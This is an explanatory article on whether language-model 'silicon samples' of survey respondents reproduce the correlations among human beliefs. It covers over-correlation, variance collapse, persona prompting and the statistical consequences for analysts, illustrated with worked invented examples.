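# Artificial consensus in language model outputs: do simulated answers keep the correlations found in human belief?

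## Related beliefs and simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model answering survey questions as if it were a particular person. Researchers often call a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample. Pollsters, marketers, social scientists and AI developers use these samples to estimate what a population thinks before surveying it, or instead of doing so. Artificial consensus is agreement among simulated respondents that the human population does not show. It can appear on a single question, when too many of them choose the same option. It can also appear across many questions, when their opinions on different issues are more closely linked than people's are, for example if everyone who takes the conservative side on taxes also takes it on climate and veterans' care.

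People's opinions are correlated too, so correlations in simulated answers are not in themselves evidence of a artificial pattern. Simulated answers should match human ones in how strong the correlations are and which opinions they connect. Current models do badly at this. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated respondents as among human ones.

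### A survey as a table

Survey results form a table with one row per respondent and one column per question. Here are ten invented people from two invented towns, who rated two proposals from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly favour).

| Respondent | Town | A new tram line | Free parking downtown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Northtown | 1 | 2 |
| B | Northtown | 2 | 1 |
| C | Northtown | 3 | 3 |
| D | Northtown | 4 | 5 |
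| E | Northtown | 5 | 4 |
| F | Southtown | 1 | 4 |
| G | Southtown | 2 | 5 |
| H | Southtown | 3 | 3 |
| I | Southtown | 4 | 1 |
| J | Southtown | 5 | 2 |

A question's answer shares, or marginal distribution, are the proportions of respondents who chose each option. In this table, one person in five chose each number on both proposals in both towns. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean answer, measures how much respondents differ on one question. The mean is 3 for each proposal in each town, so the variance is always (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2.

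The towns differ only in how the two columns go together, which correlation measures on a scale from −1 to +1. Take a person's distance from the mean on the tram, multiply it by the same person's distance from the mean on parking, and add up these products for the town. Respondent A is two points below the mean on one proposal and one point below on the other, which gives +2. Northtown's products add up to 8 and Southtown's to −8. The largest total these answers could produce is 10, so the correlations are +0.8 and −0.8. In general form, with x and y for the two answers and a bar for the mean:

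r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Suppose a language model was asked to simulate Southtown's residents and returned Northtown's rows instead. Its answer shares, means and variances would all match Southtown's exactly, so checking each question separately would not reveal the error. A council relying on these answers would expect two in five residents to favour both a tram and free parking, when nobody in Southtown does.

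With more questions, the correlations form a correlation matrix, which has an entry for every pair of questions. For 47 questions, there are 1,081 pairs. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) analyzed a matrix of that size and used a small model to explain why these correlations matter for political division. In the model, opinion on each of four issues follows the same bell curve with variance 1, and every pair of issues has correlation r. The variance of people's average positions over the four issues is then (1 + 3r) / 4. It rises from 1/4 at r = 0, where most people's liberal and conservative answers cancel out, to 1 at r = 1. As r increases, the population spreads towards two opposed ends, although the distribution of opinion on each issue stays the same.

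### Why human beliefs are related, but loosely

Logic connects some beliefs, but Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* that many other associations between beliefs have no logical basis. They attribute some of these to a common background or upbringing, and say that others spread from person to person and grow stronger as they spread.

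The classic account of how this works in politics is *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964). The political scientist Philip Converse used the word "constraint" for how well an observer can predict a person's other attitudes from one of them. Converse thought logic accounted for little of this constraint, even where it should apply. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance, yet American adults who favoured more welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. Converse gave more weight to social sources. People in the same position in society share interests and information, and so come to share combinations of views. In addition, a very small number of people develop ideas into systems, and everyone else receives the results in packages, learning *what goes with what* but often not why. Converse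 supposed, for example, that most Americans of the time had absorbed the notion that communists are atheists, but that few could have explained the connection.

If constraint increases with political information, people who follow politics closely should have more of it. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public on seven issues, using a coefficient that can be read much like a correlation. The coefficient averaged 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public for pairs of domestic issues, 0.25 and 0.11 between domestic and foreign issues, and 0.39 and 0.11 between issues and party preference. The candidates' opinions on domestic and foreign issues were therefore slightly more closely related than the public's opinions on different domestic issues. Some relations had opposite signs in the two groups. Candidates who wanted federal aid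 for education tended to be internationalists in foreign policy (0.35), while the same pair of opinions had a coefficient of −0.17 among the public. Assuming that voters combine these two opinions as politicians do would have been less accurate than assuming no connection.

Four decades later, the parties had moved far apart. Baldassarri and Gelman tested whether voters' opinions had become ideological packages too, using data from 1972 to 2004 from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of academic surveys. The average correlation between two issues was 0.15, and about two thirds of the pairs lay between 0.04 and 0.26. The correlation of issues with party identification rose by 0.05 per decade, while the correlation of issues with each other rose by only 0.02. In 2004, 40% of respondents called themselves Republicans, but only 6% of respondents were Republicans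 who also called themselves conservative, opposed abortion, and held conservative views on affirmative action and health policy. Baldassarri and Gelman concluded that people held much the same opinions as before but sorted themselves better between the parties because the parties had become easier to tell apart.

Party can come to predict opinions better while opinions still barely predict each other. If party is the only thing connecting two issues, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with party. If both of those correlations rise from 0.10 to 0.25, the product rises only from 0.01 to 0.06.

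In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication* (2019), the sociologist Austin Kozlowski said that he and James Murphy had extended the series to 2016 and found that correlations between issues had risen sharply since 2004, with the biggest jump in 2012. Hare (2021), in *Constrained Citizens?*, fitted a model that places respondents on a single left–right dimension and lets each issue's connection to that dimension change from one survey to the next. None of the fifteen issues became less connected to it between 1980 and 2016, and several, including abortion and health insurance, became much more connected. The increase extended to people who pay little attention to politics. On abortion, health insurance and the environment, the least politically sophisticated third of respondents in 2016 showed about as much constraint as the most sophisticated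 third had in the 1980s and 1990s, though a gap between the groups remained. Anyone judging a simulated public therefore needs human answers from the years it simulates, because even a faithful simulation of 2016 would look too ideological when compared with data from 2004.

Hare also reviews an older objection, that low correlations partly reflect bad measurement. Vague questions and careless answers add noise, which pulls correlations towards zero, and scales that combine several questions find more structure in public opinion than single questions do. This objection weakens Converse's case that most people lack organised beliefs. It is a weaker objection to judging silicon samples by survey correlations, at least where the simulated answers are meant to replace the answers a survey would have collected, including their noise.

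### Persona prompts and the first test of correlations

To make a language model answer as a particular person, researchers put a description of that person before the question. This persona prompt may be only a line or two, such as Bang and colleagues' example of a 45-year-old White man who is a strong Republican. It may also list opinions the person has already expressed. In one prompt, Malone and colleagues gave the model the profile of a 23-year-old married libertarian man, an agnostic, along with his recorded views on cryptids, God and whether the X-Men would beat the Avengers. They then asked it to predict whether he thought a God was needed to explain the universe. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the researcher either records the probabilities or draws one answer from them. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026),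 most evaluations generate the answer to each question independently. Only the persona text then connects a simulated person's answer about taxes with their answer about abortion.

The idea of testing simulated answers for human-like relations goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which also introduced the term silicon sampling. The share of a population casting vote V is the sum, over all backgrounds B, of P(V | B) × P(B). A model's own P(B) is skewed towards people who write on the internet, because its training text over-represents them. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the backgrounds from real participants in the ANES and used the model only for P(V | B), the probability of the vote given the background.

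Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for whether that conditional part can be trusted, and they proposed four criteria for it. The first three are that the generated text should be indistinguishable from human text, that readers should be able to infer the persona from the answers, and that the answers should follow naturally from the persona. The fourth, pattern correspondence, requires the answers to reproduce the relations between ideas, demographics and behaviour found in human data. They set no numerical threshold for any of the criteria.

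The study used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Simulated votes matched reported votes for 87% of the 2016 sample. They matched for 62% of pure independents and 97% of strong partisans, whose prompts included a party identification that nearly determined the vote.

Argyle and colleagues tested pattern correspondence with twelve questions from the 2016 ANES, including race, churchgoing, ideology, party and vote. They gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven of the questions, formatted as an interview, and had it supply the twelfth. Repeating this for every question and all 4,270 respondents took more than 50,000 prompts, and 1,782 respondents had complete data at the end. They then measured each association between answers with Cramér's V, a statistic for categorical data that runs from 0, where knowing one answer gives no information about the other, to 1. The human and simulated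 values differed by −0.026 on average, and Argyle and colleagues called the overall correspondence "stunning".

GPT-3's associations were thus slightly weaker than the human ones, whereas later studies found simulated associations that were too strong. The average also hides larger errors in both directions, which partly cancel. V for party and vote was 0.48 among people and 0.37 in the simulation. For churchgoing and talking about politics, it was 0.01 among people and 0.18 when GPT-3 supplied the churchgoing answers. The absolute differences listed in the paper's appendix average about 0.05, twice the headline figure. A later re-examination, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), therefore computed two scores for each of 66 ways of setting up the simulation. The correlation between the human and simulated V values shows whether the same pairs are strongly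 related in both, and the average size of the gap shows whether the strengths agree.

The design also made the task fairly easy. Eleven real answers put a good deal of a person's actual belief structure into the prompt, and GPT-3 had only to continue it. A model given only someone's age, sex, education and party has to supply that structure itself. Argyle and colleagues also ran a check in which GPT-3 gave both answers in each pair. The pattern was much the same, but each of those answers still rested on eleven human ones. Another check, which looks more informative in hindsight, varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Near zero, where the model almost always gives its most probable answer, GPT-3 systematically overstated the associations. It also identified every respondent as white.

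### Who needs the relations as well as the totals

Market researchers use silicon samples mainly for pretesting and pilot studies, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). In one method, which PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, a model writes a free-text reaction to a product, and the text is converted into a rating by its similarity to reference statements. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, the method ranked purchase intent about 90% as reliably as people do when asked twice. Such a ranking needs answers to only one survey question. Correlations matter once the company asks who the buyers are and what else they want. They also matter to a pollster who uses a simulated public to anticipate reactions to a message, because the total opposed to a carbon tax is of limited help unless the pollster knows how many opponents also worry about the climate.

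Social scientists use simulated respondents in opinion surveys, economic games and psychological experiments, and many of their analyses depend on correlations between answers. Regression estimates how one answer varies with others, and factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions in the correlation matrix. Argyle and colleagues recommended using simulated samples to find relationships worth studying in people. If the simulation exaggerates those relationships, researchers will spend their budget for human studies testing relationships that are weaker in people than in the simulation.

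Many developers of AI systems use value surveys for a different purpose, which is to check whether a model reflects the values of a varied public, an aim known as pluralistic alignment. Williams and colleagues describe a model that correctly reproduces the level of support for each of two policies but misses the fact that supporters of one mostly oppose the other. They add that the main theories of cultural values, such as the Inglehart–Welzel map of the world's societies, treat patterns across many questions as central, so a model that matches each question separately may still fail to represent a culture as these theories define it.

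None of these users would learn of the problem from the usual tests. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) sorts earlier evaluations into those that check whether a simulated person gave the same answer as the real one and those that compare the share of respondents giving each answer. Santurkar and colleagues compared shares on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, and Durmus and colleagues did the same across more than 60 countries. Both studies scored each question separately, and the two invented towns would get identical scores on such a test.

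## How excess correlation creates agreement that is not there

Artificial consensus comes from variance collapse when simulated answers to a single question vary less than people's answers, and from over-correlation when answers to different questions are more strongly related than people's. A silicon sample can have either fault without the other. Shi and Haupt (2026) use "artificial consensus" for over-correlation in the abstract of *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, but for variance collapse on the study's project page.

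### Agreement on five questions

Suppose a survey has five yes/no questions, and half the population says yes to each. Two people picked at random both say yes to a given question a quarter of the time and both say no a quarter of the time, so they agree on it half the time, or on 2.5 of the five questions on average. Correlation between answers to different questions does not change this average, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts are correlated.

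Correlation does affect how agreement is spread across pairs of people. If the answers are independent, two random people agree on all five questions with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the answers are perfectly correlated, the population splits into two camps that disagree on every question, so two random people agree on all five half the time and on none the other half.

For the cases in between, suppose that two equal camps take opposite positions on every question, and that each person sides with their own camp on each question with the same fixed probability. Let r be the correlation this produces between any two questions, with the answers coded so that one camp's position always counts as 1. Two members of the same camp agree on a question with probability (1 + r)/2, and members of opposite camps with probability (1 − r)/2. The chance that two random people agree on all five is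 therefore

½ · [((1 + r)/2)⁵ + ((1 − r)/2)⁵]

| Population | Saying yes to each question | Correlation | Average agreements out of 5 | Agree on all 5 | Agree on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 3% | 3% |
| Loose camps | 50% | 0.2 | 2.5 | 4% | 4% |
| Tighter camps | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% | 12% |
| Perfect camps | 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Variance collapse | 90% | 0 | 4.1 | 37% | 0.02% |

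In the last row, nearly everyone gives the same answer to each question, and average agreement rises to 4.1. Comparing answer shares with human data reveals this, because the chance that two people agree on a question is the sum of the squared shares. The same comparison shows no problem in the third and fourth rows. Over-correlation creates consensus only within each camp, and it makes total agreement and total disagreement more common by exactly the same amount, so "artificial polarisation" would describe it equally well.

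Correcting the share of respondents who give each answer does not fix the correlations either. Bang and colleagues adjusted simulated answers until these shares matched a human survey on every question. In the adjusted answers from the model Qwen, opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as correlated as they are among people. For Gemma, they were 2.4 times as correlated.

### One missing ingredient

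The two faults often occur together, and a simple model explains why. It treats each answer as the sum of something a person brings to all the questions and something particular to that person and that question. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* sets out the standard version for a three-question scale, in which every answer depends on one underlying dimension plus random error. In its plainest form, person i's answer to question j is

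xᵢⱼ = sᵢ + uᵢⱼ

The shared part s might be a general liberal or conservative outlook, and it has variance S across people. The unique part u has variance U and is unrelated to s and to the unique parts of other answers. The variance of any one answer is then S + U. Two answers by the same person have only s in common, so their covariance is S and their correlation is

r = S / (S + U)

Suppose human answers have shared variance S = 0.2 and unique variance U = 0.8, which gives a correlation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. If a simulation loses three quarters of the unique variance but keeps all of the shared variance, the correlation rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the standard deviation falls to √0.4, or 0.63. Simulated respondents who lack only unique variance will therefore look too similar to one another on each question and too consistent across questions.

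| Change to the human case | S | U | Correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Remove most of the unique part | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Replace some of the unique part with shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Halve both variances | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Remove most of the shared part | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

The third and fourth rows show the faults separately: over-correlation with a normal spread of answers, then a narrow spread with normal correlations.

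The unique part includes both stable differences, like the views of a tax-cutting conservative whose brother depends on a veterans' hospital, and noise from misreading or careless clicking. The formula does not distinguish between them, but the difference matters a great deal for any attempt at repair. Bang and colleagues argue that simulated publics lack the stable individual differences.

A persona prompt gives a model little to build such differences from. Statisticians meet the same problem when they fill gaps in patient records. *Missing Data in Clinical Research* (Austin, White and colleagues, 2021) describes conditional-mean imputation, in which a regression predicts a missing blood pressure from age and sex. All patients of the same age and sex receive the same value, which artificially strengthens the relations between variables. An older and cruder method gives everyone the overall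 mean, which shrinks the standard deviation and ignores the relation with age. A silicon sample is like a set of patient records that contholds only profiles, with every answer missing. If the model gives each persona the typical answer for its profile, all the differences between people with the same profile disappear.

Drawing answers at random from the right distribution for each profile would restore the variance but leave the correlations too low, at least when the model answers each question separately, because simulated people with the same profile would then differ at random on every question. Bang and colleagues drew each answer independently from the human answer shares within each party, without using a language model, and correlations across unrelated issues were 0.49 times the human level. A silicon sample built from separate answers can therefore be over-correlated only if the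 profile affects the model's answers far more strongly than it affects people's.

### Why this differs from range restriction

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them fill in questionnaires about work. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.55 times the human value on one questionnaire and 0.47 times on another. They call this range restriction and say it is the proximate cause of the inflated correlations they found, because there is "less variance to disagree on".

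In statistics, range restriction usually has the opposite effect and lowers the correlation. A textbook page, *Restricted Range*, gives the example of 147 workers whose grip strength correlates at 0.63 with a second measure. Among the 73 with the strongest grip, the correlation is only 0.47. Selecting the strongest workers removes much of the variation in grip strength but leaves everything else that affects the second measure, so those other factors explain a larger share of the remaining variation in that measure. Removing variation in the shared part of the one-factor model also lowers the correlation, as the last row of the table shows.

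The effect has long misled people who evaluate entrance examinations. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites Cyril Burt's description of a "time-honoured fallacy", which is to judge an examination by how well it ranks the candidates who passed. Those candidates are similar in the ability that the examination measures, so a useful test can look nearly worthless. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct restriction, such as admission to Austrian medical schools by entrance examination alone, from indirect restriction, where selection works through some other variable. A poll of one party's members is restricted indirectly, and it leaves out the differences between parties and any correlation they produced.

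As an exception, McGuire (1986), in *The occurrence of an increase in correlation with explicit selection*, used a small data set to show that a correlation can be higher in the selected group than among all applicants. But the predictor's standard deviation was also larger in the selected group, whereas the standard deviations of simulated answers shrink.

Classical range restriction applies when a sample leaves out kinds of people, and it would lower the correlations in a silicon sample whose personas all came from one party. The loss of unique variance applies when the sample includes all kinds of people but each of them answers too typically. A narrower range does not change correlations by itself. If every answer moved halfway towards the mean of its question, the standard deviations would halve and the correlations would stay the same.

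For example, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report in the follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid*, that the answers of gpt-5.4-mini had about 0.28 times the human standard deviation on the median question, a larger loss of variance than in most of the models. Yet the mean correlation between its answers was 0.23, close to the 0.22 among the 263 employees.

The loss of unique variance is only part of the explanation, because the models also lose shared variance. Across 47 text-generating models, the median of the mean correlations was 0.36. If the models had lost only unique variance, a rise from 0.22 to 0.36 would leave the standard deviation at 0.78 of the human value, but the earlier study found about half. In the one-factor model, a correlation of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.5 require shared variance (S) to fall from 0.22 to 0.09 and unique variance (U) from 0.78 to 0.16. On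 this rough estimate, correlations rise because models lose a larger proportion of the unique variance (about four fifths) than of the shared variance (about three fifths).

### From a party label to a bloc

The camps in the five-question example could be political parties. Let R² be the share of the variance on a question that the differences between party averages account for. What remains is disagreement within the parties:

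variance within parties = total variance × (1 − R²)

At R² = 0.1, the standard deviation within a party is 0.95 times that of the whole population, so party members differ from one another nearly as much as people in the population do. At R² = 0.5 the ratio is 0.71, and at R² = 1 each party is unanimous.

In the example with two equal camps, R² is also the correlation between any two questions, because the answers are related only through camp membership. If R² rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance that two members of the same camp agree on all five questions rises from 8% to 24%. Bang and colleagues found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance among simulated Americans as among real ones. They describe party as close to a sufficient statistic for a simulated respondent, meaning that once the party is known, the rest of the profile adds little information about the respondent's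 answers.

A model can produce such blocs while getting the overall totals right. Suppose that 60% of one party and 40% of an equally large rival party favour each of two policies, and that only party connects the two opinions. Party then explains 4% of the variance on each policy, and the correlation between the policies is 0.04. If a model gives every persona the most probable answer for its party, everyone in the first party favours both policies and everyone in the second opposes both. The correlation is now 1, although half the population still favours each policy. This probably explains why GPT-3 overstated associations when Argyle and colleagues tested it with the temperature close to zero.

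Any label in the prompt can have the same effect if the model has learned which answer is more common among people with that label and gives that answer for nearly all of them.

### What an analyst would conclude

An analyst with an over-correlated sample will find too few dimensions of disagreement. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of questions that accounts for the most variance, then for the next best combination, and so on. When all k questions have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for a share of

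(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four questions, the share is (1 + 3r)/4, where r is the correlation. Baldassarri and Gelman's model of a dividing public uses the same expression. With ten questions, the share is 30% at a correlation of 0.22 and 42% at 0.36.

Several studies measure distortion by the share of variance that the leading components explain. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, use the first component's share as one of two measures of constraint, and find substantially more constraint among personas simulated by 28 models than among Americans. Shi and Haupt use six components, which explain 22.4% of the variance among philosophers and 28 to 34% among simulated philosophers. An analyst who treated simulated answers as equivalent to human ones could decide that several questions measure the same thing and drop them, even though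 they divide real people in different ways.

Questionnaire scales will also look more reliable than they are. Researchers who want to add several questions into one score usually report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions vary together. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the standardised form, where r̄ is the mean correlation between k questions:

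α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

For ten questions, alpha is 0.74 when the mean correlation is 0.22 and 0.85 when it is 0.36. By a common rule of thumb, the first value indicates an acceptable scale and the second a good one.

This error can lead someone who designs a questionnaire from simulated answers to include too few questions. At the simulated correlation of 0.36, five questions give an alpha of 0.74, so the analyst might cut the scale from ten questions to five. At the human correlation of 0.22, five questions give an alpha of only 0.59. The human survey would need about twenty questions to reach the alpha of 0.85 that the simulation gave with ten.

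A scale can also have a high alpha when it measures two things. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* warns that consistency between questions is necessary but not sufficient for a scale to measure a single trait. For example, ten questions, five on each of two traits, with correlations of 0.5 within a trait and 0.1 between traits, have an alpha of 0.79. If a model blurs the traits so that correlations between questions on different traits rise to 0.4, alpha rises to 0.89. Anyone who treats alpha as a mark of quality would then rate the less accurate simulation higher.

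Over-correlation also affects how researchers plan studies of people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė list pilot studies and power calculations among the near-term uses of silicon samples. A power calculation determines how many participants a study needs to detect an effect. A study needs about 29 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. If the true correlation is 0.2, it needs about 194, and a study with 29 would miss the effect more than four times out of five.

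When correlations are inflated, estimates from causal analyses can be inflated by a larger factor. In a mediation analysis, researchers estimate how much of the effect of X on Y passes through a third variable M, for example from attitudes to performance through engagement at work. They calculate this indirect effect by multiplying the effect of X on M by the effect of M on Y with X held constant. If all three variables merely correlate at r with one another, the product is r²/(1 + r). Raising r from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5, raises the product from 0.03 to 0.17, a factor of five. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked seven pathways that had no significant indirect effect in the human data and found a significant one for four of them in the pooled simulated answers.

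Marketers and campaign strategists are more likely to look for segments, groups of people who want similar things. Five yes/no questions allow 32 sets of answers. In the example with two camps, 20% of people match one camp on all five questions when the correlation is 0.2, and 45% do when it is 0.5. The share of people with mixed answers therefore falls from the 80% that a human survey would find to 55%, and a clustering program will more easily split the sample into two neat groups.

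The groups may also contain the wrong people. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) clustered respondents by their real answers and again by the answers a model predicted for them. The two groupings agreed only weakly for every survey subject and persona design. Some designs preserved the amount of variation in the answers better than they preserved which respondents were grouped together.

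When the analyst defines segments in advance by age, education or politics, simulated answers can exaggerate the differences between them or show differences that do not exist. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), simulated respondents overstate the difference between two segments by a factor of roughly two to four. In the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries, opinions on the government's responsibility for people's welfare differed by less than 5 percentage points between levels of education, but in the simulation they differed by 74 points. Among Americans, the share with a great deal of confidence in banks was between 13% and 24% in all seven political groups from left to right, while in the simulated answers politics determined about two thirds of the response. A bank that relied on the simulation would prepare separate campaigns for liberals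 and conservatives, even though its customers are not divided in this way.

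## Collecting human and simulated answers that can be compared

To test whether simulated answers keep human correlations, researchers need each person's individual answers, not just the percentage who gave each answer. Large academic surveys such as the ANES and the World Values Survey release files with one row per respondent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė released a smaller file with the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions.

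The number of people in a sample limits how precisely the human correlations can be estimated. The standard error of a correlation measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in who was sampled. It is roughly (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), where r is the correlation and n is the number of people. For a true correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.10 with 85 people, 0.06 with 263 and 0.02 with 2,012.

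The researcher then turns the background columns of each row into a persona and leaves out the answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this at several levels of detail. At the lowest level, the model answered as a generic Lithuanian employee. The next levels added gender and age, then managerial role and education. The full profile also included years in the job, sector, organisation size and two ratings of how much change the person faced at work.

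The persona's level of detail matters most when the model answers each question separately, because only the persona then connects the answers. But more detail does not guarantee better answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared prompts with and without demographic details for two small models and found no consistent overall gain from including them. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave models a Taiwanese respondent's answers to some questions and had them predict the answers to others. The predictions were right 52% of the time, within 6 percentage points of a statistical model trained on the same population. As in the test by Argyle and colleagues, the real answers in the prompt make prediction easier than demographics alone would.

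In pilot runs by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, several models kept choosing the midpoint of the scale unless the prompt included instructions to use the full range and avoid socially desirable answers. The midpoint answers reduced both the standard deviations and the correlations.

### Separate questions or one conversation

In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways of presenting a questionnaire to a model. In single-item presentation, the model receives each question in a new conversation. In sequential presentation, it receives the questions one at a time in the same conversation and can see its earlier answers. In battery presentation, it receives all the questions at once and answers them in one response.

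Most researchers avoid putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reviewed 75 preprints and found that 66 asked one question or a small block at a time and then reset the model, while 17 asked for a large set of answers at once. Eight did both. Few explained the choice, but some mentioned that models handle long prompts badly or that earlier questions might influence later answers. People cannot reset their memories between questions, so survey researchers have long had to deal with question-order effects.

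The choice matters for correlation because the covariance between two simulated answers has two sources. Let X and Y be the answers, P the persona, and E[X | P] the average answer that persona would give to X over many runs. Then

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(E[X | P], E[Y | P]) + E[Cov(X, Y | P)]

The covariance between personas is positive if personas with high average answers to X also have high average answers to Y. The covariance within personas is positive if, over repeated runs of one persona, a high answer to X tends to come with a high answer to Y. Among people, the within-persona part reflects everything a profile omits. Two women of the same age, education and party can still differ on several issues, and those differences can be related. Asking each question in a fresh conversation sets this part to zero because, as *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* points out, it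 pairs answers at random among simulated respondents who share a profile.

Showing the model its earlier answers can restore the missing covariance, but it can also add too much. Suppose a persona is equally likely to answer yes or no to each of two questions. If the questions are asked in separate conversations, the answers have a correlation of zero. If the second prompt includes the first answer and the model repeats it with probability q, the correlation is 2q − 1. A q of 0.6 gives 0.2, a plausible value for two political opinions, and a q of 0.8 gives 0.6. A model that repeats its earlier answer a little too often will produce much stronger correlations than people do.

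Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, with all the questions in one conversation, and treated each sampled conversation as a respondent. On Libovický's measure of overall correlation strength, Americans scored about 1.66. Qwen scored 3.33 when it gave only numbers, but 1.52 when it wrote a justification before each answer. Justifications instead raised Mistral's score, from 1.77 to 2.80. The same questionnaire can thus make a model look over-correlated or slightly under-correlated, depending on whether it justifies its answers.

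Lam and colleagues compared the two approaches with one model, GPT-5.4, running the profiles of 2,012 respondents from Singapore 30 times each in each mode. Associations between opinions on immigration were too weak in both modes, and associations between moral judgements were too strong. Asking everything in one call came closer to the human pattern in both areas. The associations it produced correlated with the human ones at 0.42 for immigration and 0.69 for morality, compared with 0.28 and 0.57 in the other mode.

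This is weaker evidence about separate conversations than it seems, because the model's context could include its other answers on immigration in both modes. The slower mode used blocks of questions as well as single questions, and the sample prompt puts all eight immigration questions in one block.

Other studies also found advantages to asking questions together, but they did not measure correlations. Kreutner and colleagues collected 10.8 million simulated ratings of social groups from ten models. With the largest Llama model, asking all 16 questions at once brought the distribution of answers within subgroups about 8% closer to the human one than asking them separately did, but individual accuracy barely changed. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped related questions in one prompt and put the easier ones first, so that a prediction about the importance of religion, for example,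 could inform a later one about same-sex marriage. This generally improved accuracy and more than halved the number of tokens used (the word fragments that models process). The benefit depends on the early predictions being right, because an error in one would affect later answers.

### Sampled answers and probabilities

At temperature 0, a persona gives nearly the same answers every time, so almost all the correlation comes from differences between personas. Higher temperatures add variation within each persona. Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė requested 0.7, but Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepted the parameter, and their software ran the GPT-5 models at the default.

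Some researchers read the probability of each option from the model instead of sampling an answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes two difficulties with this. Many providers return probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so an unlikely option may have none, and a model may begin with words such as "My answer is" instead of the name of an option. The paper compares eight methods across 32 million simulated answers. Making the model choose one listed option generally matched individual people best, while having it write out a probability for every option best matched the answer shares of subgroups.

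Researchers can also create over-correlation if they calculate each persona's average answer from the probabilities and then correlate the averages. This leaves out the variation of single answers around each average. That variation is unique variance, and losing unique variance raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 in the one-factor example. Only answers drawn from the probabilities are comparable with a survey in which each person answered once.

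### Individuals and group averages

The same thing happens, usually on a larger scale, when researchers average over groups of people. A correlation between group averages can differ greatly from the correlation between individuals' answers, which social scientists call the ecological problem. In this invented example, four people in each of three regions rate two proposals from 1 to 5.

| Region | Ratings by the four residents (first proposal, second proposal) | Average ratings |
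|---|---|---|
| East | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | 2, 2 |
| Centre | (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2), (4, 4) | 3, 3 |
| West | (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3), (5, 5) | 4, 4 |

The correlation is 1 across the regional averages, 0.4 across the twelve people, and zero within each region.

The regional averages do not determine the sign of the correlation across individuals. If two residents of East answer (1, 3) and the other two answer (3, 1), and the other regions follow the same pattern, each region's answer shares and averages stay the same. The correlation between the averages is still 1, but the correlation across individuals is −0.2. If everyone instead gives the same answer to both questions, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3) in East, both correlations are 1.

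Williams and colleagues drew 500 separate answers to each question for each of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, and correlated the groups' mean answers. This tests whether a model reproduces which way each group leans on each question, but not whether simulated individuals combine opinions as people do, because there is no reason to treat the 17th answer on taxes and the 17th answer on abortion as the same person's.

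*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* proves that shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group leaves a score of this kind unchanged. In a test on the World Values Survey, a program drew each simulated respondent's answers independently from the human answer shares for that respondent's group, so the respondents had no individual belief structure beyond what their group gave them. The program scored 0.994, and two random halves of the human sample scored 0.995 against each other.

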